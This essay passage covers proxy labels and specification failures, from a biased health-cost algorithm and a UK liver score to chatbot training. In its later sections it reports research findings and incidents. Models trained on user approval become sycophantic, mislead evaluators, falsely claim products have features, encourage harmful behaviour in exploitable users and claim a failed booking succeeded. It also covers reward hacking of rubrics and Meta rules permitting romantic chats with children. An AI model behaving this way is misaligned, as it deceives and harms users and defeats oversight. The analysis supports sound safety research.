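Obermeyer and colleagues consider the models notably similar except in racial composition. That seems to slightly understate the cost label's weakness, since the model trained on chronic conditions captured 41% more of those conditions than the model trained on cost.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the patients with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked instead, 26.9% would have been Black.

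The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with one that combined health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training method, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues then planned with the manufacturer to put better labels into a future version. They hoped that other companies would follow, but warned that their experience with this manufacturer might not be typical.

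### What a monitor on cost would have found

If the hospital had compared predicted with actual spending at the end of each year, the monitor would have raised no alarm, because the predictions would have been close to the bills. Actual spending comes from the same kind of claims data as the training labels, so the comparison would have relied on the same poor label.

Splitting the results by race would hardly have revealed the problem, because at equal scores Black patients cost only 3% or 4% more, although they averaged one more chronic condition. Comparing the algorithm with rival products would not have helped either, because the Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms. A drift monitor would have had no change to detect as long as the gap between illness and spending stayed the same from year to year.

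Linking the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs in the hospital's health records exposed the fault. A monitor on cost could not have found it, because scores and bills could look the same whether or not cost was an equally good guide to need in both groups. But the manufacturer was able to repeat the analysis on its own data, so it must already have held the information it needed to find the fault at any time by comparing scores with illness in each group.

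A second, unbiased label is better at revealing a gap between groups than at ruling one out. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) treats a label as unbiased if, among people with the same value of the target, it does not depend on their group. If two groups with equal scores differ on such a label, they must also differ on the target. But they may differ on the target even when the label shows no difference, because noise in the label can hide the gap. In the paper's simulation, the gap looked smaller on the noisier of two unbiased labels.

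Mhasawade and colleagues assume that the number of chronic conditions is an unbiased label for health. This is debatable because people who see doctors less often may also get fewer diagnoses. If that is true of Black patients, the count understates the gap. How to recognise a biased label when no unbiased one is available remains an open question.

Correcting a model against the wrong reference can also make it worse. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a cost model on the synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. At the 55th percentile, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race to the inputs removed that difference but widened the gap in chronic conditions between the two groups. A fairness monitor on cost would have recorded the change as an improvement.

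### When better predictions of the label are worse for the target

Other inputs can have the same effect as race. Developers often give a model all the data they have, assuming that useless inputs do no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that such inputs can do harm when the label is a biased stand-in for the target.

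Their main example is a model that predicts arrests because nobody has records of all crimes. Two people may have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. They are more likely to be arrested again but, if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, less likely to offend again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

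Let Y be the target, Y′ the label, X the existing inputs and Z the new ones. Let Ŷ_X and Ŷ_XZ be the best predictions of the label without and with Z. When developers add Z, the mean squared error on the target changes by

E[(Ŷ_XZ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = G − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X)]

G is the reduction in mean squared error on the label, E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]. It is never negative, and here it adds to the error on the target because it measures how far the new inputs move the predictions. The covariance measures whether the predictions move in the right direction. If, among people with the same X, the new predictions are unrelated to the target or fall as it rises, then adding Z makes the model worse at predicting the target whenever it changes the predictions.

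In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with the same diagnoses on file, half live near a hospital and half live far away. Those who live far away see doctors less often, so they have lower bills but become sicker.

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions next year (target) | 4 | 5 |
| Cost next year in thousands of dollars (label) | 6 | 3 |
| Predicted cost without distance | 4.5 | 4.5 |
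| Predicted cost with distance | 6 | 3 |

The average cost is $1,000 per condition, so a predicted cost of 4.5 (in thousands of dollars) can also serve as a prediction of 4.5 conditions. Adding distance cuts the squared error on cost from 2.25 to 0 but raises the error on conditions from 0.25 to 4, an increase of 3.75. The formula gives the same result, since G is 2.25 and the covariance is −0.75, so the change is 2.25 − 2(−0.75) = 3.75.

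If the programme has 100 places, the model that uses distance gives them all to the patients nearby, who have 400 conditions between them. The model that leaves distance out gives both groups the same score, and a random draw would then reach patients with about 450 conditions. A monitor that checks predictions of cost would find no errors in the model that uses distance, even though it is the worse of the two.

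Squared error is not always the right guide to who gets a place, though, because only the order of patients matters for a programme with limited places. If the patients nearby had 5 conditions and those far away had 4, adding distance would still raise the squared error on conditions from 0.25 to 1, because it would exaggerate the difference between the groups, but it would now put the sicker patients first.

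Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the effect in the synthetic health data too. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

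The crime analysis had to use a simulated target, and which model did better depended on the assumed relationship between neighbourhood and offending. The theorem is hard to apply in practice because its condition involves the target, which nobody has recorded. When the label differs from the target only by independent random noise, the usual advice that more inputs help generally holds.

### When the decision changes the label

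Another problem arises when the decision affects what gets recorded. A company cannot know which of the applicants it rejected would have stayed, and courts can observe re-arrest only among defendants they release. A decision can also change the label for the people it selects. For example, enrolling patients in a care programme may improve their health while raising their bills.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, looked for this in the synthetic health data. They split patients into high and low cost at the 55th percentile, and did the same for illness. Among all patients, 37% of those with low illness had high costs, and 38% of those with high illness had low costs. Among the 452 enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%.

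Closer supervision could explain this, because it would produce more bills for the same illness. But the hospital did not enrol patients at random, so those enrolled may have differed from other patients before they joined. The finding probably does not undermine the evidence for the racial gap, because Obermeyer and colleagues found no sign that the programme affected Black and White patients differently.

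Monitoring is difficult because the system can help cause the outcomes it predicts. A patient with a high score joins the programme, sees more nurses and runs up larger bills, which makes the high score look accurate.

Developers can correct for a faulty label if they know how often it is wrong. Suppose a patient's true risk of some outcome, given a particular decision, is p. If α is the chance that the label records an outcome that did not happen and β is the chance that it misses one that did, the label will be positive with probability

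q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

The error rates α and β can differ between people who receive the intervention and those who don't. In one simulation, the label missed 40% of the outcomes among untreated people. A model trained on these labels was only 51% accurate about the true outcome, even though it handled the two groups separately. Correcting for the known error rates and for who had received the intervention raised accuracy to 74%, close to the 77% achieved by a model trained on the true outcomes.

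In practice, developers can learn q from the data but not p. To work out both error rates, they need outside knowledge, such as the true risk for two kinds of patient. A common assumption is that some patients are certain to have the outcome. When Guerdan and colleagues made this assumption with data from a health insurance experiment, the highest true risk was only about 85%, and the correction performed poorly. They could check this because they had created the faulty labels by altering correct ones.

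### A liver score that counts five years

In March 2018 the UK began to offer livers from brain-dead donors under a new national scheme. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the previous system offered livers to transplant centres by region, and centres then chose among their patients by need. The new scheme ranks most adult patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the score as the patient's estimated five-year survival with the offered liver minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. The score uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient, according to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

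The scheme's stated aims have no five-year limit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page lists them as gaining more life-years from transplanted livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list. According to the organisation's allocation policy, the working group behind the scheme wanted the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from registration. In 2014 the group recommended ranking by benefit because benefit combines a patient's need with what they would gain from a particular liver.

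The limit could matter a great deal for younger patients. In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old would live an average of 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, a gain of 2 years. A 65-year-old would live 1 year without a transplant and 4.4 with one, a gain of 3.4 years. The 65-year-old therefore gets the liver. If, with a transplant, the younger patient would have lived another 30 years after those five and the older patient another 10, the scheme has lost life-years even though it followed its score exactly.

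Some evidence suggests an age gap, but it is not conclusive. The website agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. A longer wait alone does not show that the score is wrong, because the older patients may have been closer to death.

The scheme's monitors mostly track outcomes over shorter periods. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, found that 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. One-year survival after a transplant had not changed significantly. The review found a significant change in the ages of people receiving these livers, so the monitoring data included a relevant signal. Whether this change is a fault depends on how much weight to give to survival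 beyond the fifth year.

NHS Blood and Transplant has corrected the score in other ways. It updated the survival estimates in 2022, and in 2023 it removed the effect of whether the patient was in hospital. In late 2025 its statisticians were still evaluating changes from a formal review of the scheme, to make sure "that no patients are disadvantaged".

The five-year limit is easier to defend than using cost as a label for health needs. Longer forecasts need decades of records and are likely to be less reliable, and many people would prioritize whoever will die soonest, regardless of total life-years.

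### The case for proxies

Proxies are rarely avoidable. Health has no single measure, and diagnoses, laboratory results and avoidable costs are also proxies for it. Critics of the cost label could compare it only with other labels, not with need itself.

Cost was also a reasonable first choice of target. Insurers already record it, sicker people cost more on average, and the care programmes were partly meant to save money. An insurer setting next year's budget does need to predict cost, so the same model would have the right specification for that use.

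This is a weaker defence of using total cost to choose patients than it seems, because care programmes mainly prevent emergencies and increase spending on primary care. The model trained on avoidable costs captured 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost, and it selected about 50% more Black patients. Even a hospital that wanted only to save money would therefore have had a reason to change the label.

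Disagreement about the target is harder to resolve. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hospitals want to enrol the patients who will benefit most and assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. But some very ill people may gain little from an extra nurse. For them, a model that predicted illness perfectly would have a good label for the wrong target. The liver score estimates benefit directly, but people can still disagree about how many years it should count. Similar disputes arise over child welfare, where a model may predict long-term outcomes while social workers worry about a child's immediate safety. They also arise over news feeds that aim for engagement. More data cannot settle these disputes, so they fall to the people who review the objective.

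Data can still help to compare labels. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, suggests training a model on one proxy and testing it on several others that experts consider reasonable. Good results on all of them are some evidence that the proxy is sound, but weaker evidence if the proxies share a weakness, for example if they are all measures of health that depend on patients seeing a doctor. The comparison also needs to break down results by group. In the hospital's data, changing the label moved the overall shares of cost and illness by only three or four percentage points but nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

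## Rewards based on approval, and written rules that permit harm

A chatbot's developers cannot record the right answer to every possible question, so they cannot train it on labels alone. They also use reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names several things the company considers when it scores answers, such as whether they are correct, safe, consistent with its written guidance and popular with users. The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum. For a prompt x and an answer y,

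r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Some reward signals come from models that predict human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to reward agreement. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

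Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

π(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

where π is the model before training and β is larger the harder training pushes towards high scores.

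Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. An accuracy signal gives one point for a correction, an approval signal gives one point for agreement, and β is 5. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on approval, training cuts agreement to 14%. With the weights swapped, training raises it to 54%. Both models behave as their rewards specify, so a monitor that tracked the reward would report success in either case.

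A model that almost never agrees with the false belief before training will change little unless the reward gap is very large. Shapira and colleagues found experimentally that the reward favoured agreement on many prompts, and that the reward gap predicted which way behaviour would move. They reserve the term "specification failure" for rewards that are supposed to check correctness directly, such as software tests, and attribute a bias in a learned reward to the people who gave the feedback. But if the developers wanted true answers, either kind of faulty reward fails to match what they intended.

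### Approval and benefit

People can approve of an answer that does them no good because they cannot check it, its harms come later or it flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that sided with some of them and not with others. On a seven-point scale, the people it sided with rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

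The study measured intentions straight after the chat. Nobody established who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. A companion experiment partly addressed this problem by using disputes in which online forum readers had judged the narrator to be wrong, and the effects were larger. Cheng and colleagues published the work in *Science* in 2026, reporting three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

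### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

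Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test tasks, generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests comparing a small group of users who had the new model with other users, and those who had it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive test results, and decided to launch.

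The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

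The A/B tests could not have shown whether the update was good for users. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on such ratings. A higher approval rate could have meant either that the model had become more helpful or that it had become more flattering. The offline evaluations missed the sycophancy because OpenAI had no launch test for it.

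Yet the failure was detectable. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update was a malfunction by that standard. A monitor that checked sampled conversations against the relevant passage would have had a good chance of catching it. The expert testers, who knew the Model Spec well, noticed something was off before launch, and OpenAI recognised the problem within three days of starting the rollout. It probably helped that the change was sudden, since millions of people could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before.

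OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the A/B tests look good. In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should be a better proxy than instant reactions, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with advice that harms them.

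### Training a chatbot to collect hearts

Meta researchers have published a more detailed account of the same kind of reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart emoji. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta's chatbot a week later. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. (Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weighted sum is a simplification here.)

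In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with no weight on them, though the rate rose only from about 1 per 1,000 messages to 1.28 per 1,000. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one, and the share of the chatbot's messages with that word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In some conversations it said goodbye at every turn.

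Across ten earlier models, the predicted number of hearts correlated at 0.95 with the number users gave. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the prediction to screen new models before release, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The prediction alone would have put the version that kept saying goodbye in first place, and the high correlation would have made that ranking look trustworthy. The separate helpfulness score, based on trained annotators' judgments, showed that this version was less helpful.

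### Experiments on training for approval

The best-known controlled experiment comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It used two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program. After the models were trained, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% or from 47% to 70%, depending on the reward model, and the share of incorrect programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

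These results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model usually saw only the beginning of each passage. In about 87% of cases, that excerpt did not contain enough information to answer correctly. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could reward arguments for sounding right but could not check them against the text. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on users' feedback can encourage a model to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how much it happens in ordinary RLHF.

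The flaw they found is informative because real users often resemble that reward model. Someone who asks a chatbot about a product or an illness may be unable to check the answer when they rate it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with a shopping assistant that could see each product's features when the shopper could not. They trained one version on ratings given at the end of the chat and another on ratings given after a simulation had shown how the purchase turned out. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. Then 200 people each tried one version, rated it, found out whether their purchase met their needs, and rated it again.

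| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On the benefit scale, buying nothing counts as 0 and buying something that lacks the required feature counts as −1. The assistant trained on immediate ratings therefore left people worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. A monitor that tracked ratings at the end of the chat would have missed this, because the two versions' ratings differed by 0.05, which could easily be chance.

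A related study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), trained an assistant for immediate user satisfaction and then had it describe products to shoppers. When a product lacked a feature the shopper wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it 68% of the time, up from 12% before training. The model's internal probabilities suggest that it had stopped reporting the facts but had mostly not become confused about them.

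Average approval can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on simulated thumbs-up ratings from people seeking help with problems such as addiction. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others sensible advice. In another task, the model learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight. The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the study shows that such a reward can teach a model to behave this way, but not how often this happens in real products.

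### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Written rules can be wrong in the same way as a reward. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the report, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed false claims about real people if the chatbot added a disclaimer.

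A compliance monitor that used these rules would have flagged the prohibited descriptions of younger children but passed a romantic conversation with a 14-year-old. It might have reported a very low rate of violations. Contractors who rated training examples by the same rules would have marked the romantic replies as acceptable, so the reward could have had the same fault.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors, and that Meta had removed them. If so, Meta had two conflicting sets of rules, and a monitor based on the policies Stone cited could have flagged the conversations. Stone also admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently, so some of the chats may have been malfunctions under them.

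It is less clear what Meta intended. According to the document, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. If they wanted what the rules allowed, the rules accurately expressed a bad intent. If they overlooked or misjudged the passages, this was a specification failure that a review by several departments did not catch. Meta retracted the passages only after they came to light, as US senator Josh Hawley (2025) complained in a letter to the company. Senator Edward Markey had written to Meta in 2023 about the dangers of chatbots for minors. Later in August, according to The Decoder (2025), a Meta spokeswoman admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and announced interim restrictions for teenagers.

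### Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is a much shorter specification, and a developer can change it without retraining the model. Around the 4 July weekend in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*. xAI then paused Grok's replies.

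xAI blamed a different change. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it said that a code update late on 7 July had made Grok "deviate from its intended behavior". According to the technology site ITC.ua (2025), the update had accidentally restored old instructions to be as direct as possible and not to worry about offending politically correct people. If so, Grok was following instructions that xAI no longer meant to give it, and automatically comparing the live prompt with the approved one would have caught the mistake. The Decoder called the explanation flimsy. The two changes came within a few days of each other, so their timing is weak evidence of which was responsible.

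Grok is a weaker example than Meta's rules because neither set of instructions called for antisemitism, and the published prompt required evidence for controversial claims. A monitor that enforced this requirement could have flagged the posts.

### Looking for faults in written rules

Before anyone is harmed, researchers can test a set of rules by looking for situations in which the rules conflict or give no clear answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that how these situations are resolved depends on the people who rate answers and on the training process.

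In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that the chatbot Claude had expressed in real conversations. They drew random pairs of these values and had language models write requests in which the two conflicted, producing more than 300,000 distinct scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers used the spread of the scores to measure how much the twelve models disagreed.

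They then asked three models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed public specification at the time. All five failed the check in 0.7% of the scenarios on which they largely agreed, and in 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them. In one case, supplying potentially risky information would have broken a safety rule, but refusing would have broken the rule to "assume best intentions".

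Other scenarios revealed gaps. In one, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer means of protection while others offered nothing. The judges marked every answer as compliant, and a compliance monitor would also have missed the difference in quality.

The judges often disagreed. One flagged 48% of answers as problematic and the other two about 36%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed, for example, over whether a science curriculum that left out evolution at a parent's request broke the rule on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disputes to ambiguous wording. But requests designed to set two values against each other are hard to judge under any rules, and five models from one company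 may fail together because they share a training flaw. People still have to read the flagged scenarios to decide whether the rules are at fault.

This method depends on disagreement, so it is poorly suited to finding rules that are clear but harmful. Meta's rule on romantic conversations left little room for interpretation, so models that followed it would have given similar answers, and judges using it would have agreed that those answers complied.

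## Flawed grading rubrics and answer keys

Written rules such as Meta's apply to every conversation. For open-ended questions in medicine or science, developers can also write a separate list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, for each question and train a model on how well its answers score. A rubric for a medical question might give 10 points for advising urgent care, 5 for naming three possible causes and −5 for inventing a reference. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria apply to each answer.

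Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and let g_k be 1 if the judge decides that it holds and 0 otherwise. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

R = [ Σ w_k g_k (over positive weights) + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |w_k|

An answer that advises urgent care, names only two causes and invents nothing scores (10 + 0 + 5) / 20 = 0.75. Rubrics are attractive because anyone can read the criteria, whereas a reward model that predicts human approval is a black box.

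A rubric-based score can mislead because the judge misapplies the criteria, or because the criteria omit or misstate what matters. A better judge reduces the first problem, a malfunction of the grading, but not the second, a specification failure, because it applies the flawed criteria more faithfully.

Vague wording makes it harder to tell a flawed rubric from a judge's mistake. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines vary, but the judge gave it credit. If the criterion had been "considers the patient's location", the judge would arguably have been right. Fan and Yoon also took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had another model delete the content that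 criterion required. One judge still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and another to 69.8%.

### A better judge, and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two kinds of error. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in separate runs on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, and held out 1,391 medical and 2,201 science prompts for testing. For each subject, they used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in another. A panel of three more capable models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the results but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

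Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied a claim, or matched the general topic instead of the specific point.

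These comparisons could reveal only the training judge's errors, because the judge and the panel used the same rubric. To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to choose between answers from the trained model and the base model (the same model before this training), once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. Of the 500 prompts compared, 432 had a clear winner under both methods. On 304 of those, the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it.

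The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Base model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

A stronger training judge helped. By one panel member's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But no run produced a model that the judges without a rubric preferred to its starting model.

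The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics, and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is easy to create because an expert can list what a good answer contains but not every way an answer might mislead. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The model met 60% of the criteria that asked for safety disclaimers, up from 26%, but the judges rated its answers as slightly less safe.

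The longer answers contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims overall. Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, those that met more inclusion criteria had more errors in total but about the same proportion of errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence that inclusion criteria caused the decline is only correlational, because they didn't retrain the model on a rebalanced rubric. They also trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. All their judges were language models, which may share blind spots.

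Another problem is that the supposedly "rubric-free" second set of judges had instructions to rate five qualities and pay special attention to factual errors. Two of those qualities, conciseness and relevance, count against a long answer. The experiment therefore compared two specifications and found that they conflict. I still expect most patients would prefer the second, although nobody asked them.

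Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, collect the answers it writes, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. When that likelihood stops rising, the model has stopped learning from the rubric. In the runs with a weak judge, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept climbing. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving until training ended, although judges without the rubric preferred the base model. The signal can help detect a bad judge, but it can't detect flaws in the rubric because it uses the rubric as its reference.

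### Minor points that pay for a vital one

Adding up the scores for each criterion can let minor criteria outweigh a vital one. Suppose a rubric has one vital criterion worth 10 points and eight minor ones worth 5 each. A short answer that meets the vital criterion and three minor ones scores 25 out of 50. A long answer that misses the vital criterion but meets six minor ones scores 30, so training will favour it.

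*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), a study of medical advice, measured the effect on another small model, Qwen3-4B. The study scored answers for coverage, using detailed rubrics like those used in training, and for appropriateness, using separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training. Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. In one, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. A user who wrote only "My baby has a fever" received a 10,890-character answer that failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion warned against an emergency referral so wordy that it might distract the user from seeking care.

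The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the change from paraphrasing an answer. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by dropping the main advice and adding a medical term. This kind of test takes few resources and examines the reward directly, before a model is trained on it.

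Mahmoud and colleagues blamed incomplete rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the cause by varying the reward, and put more of the blame on adding up the scores.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on vital criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
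| Weighted sum, plus one criterion on suitability | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, plus the suitability criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so summing them does matter. But keeping the ordinary sum and adding one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking recovered almost as much. The researchers set that result aside because the new criterion resembles what the physicians' criteria test. Still, it is the result we would expect if the rubrics had also left something out.

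The reweighting result supports the same conclusion. Tripling the weight of the vital criterion would put the short answer ahead in the invented example, but tripling the weight of vital criteria in the experiment did not improve appropriateness. One possible reason is that the trained model often did give the key advice somewhere in a long answer, and no criterion penalized burying it. Both explanations are probably partly right. Even with both changes, the model finished 11 points below where it began.

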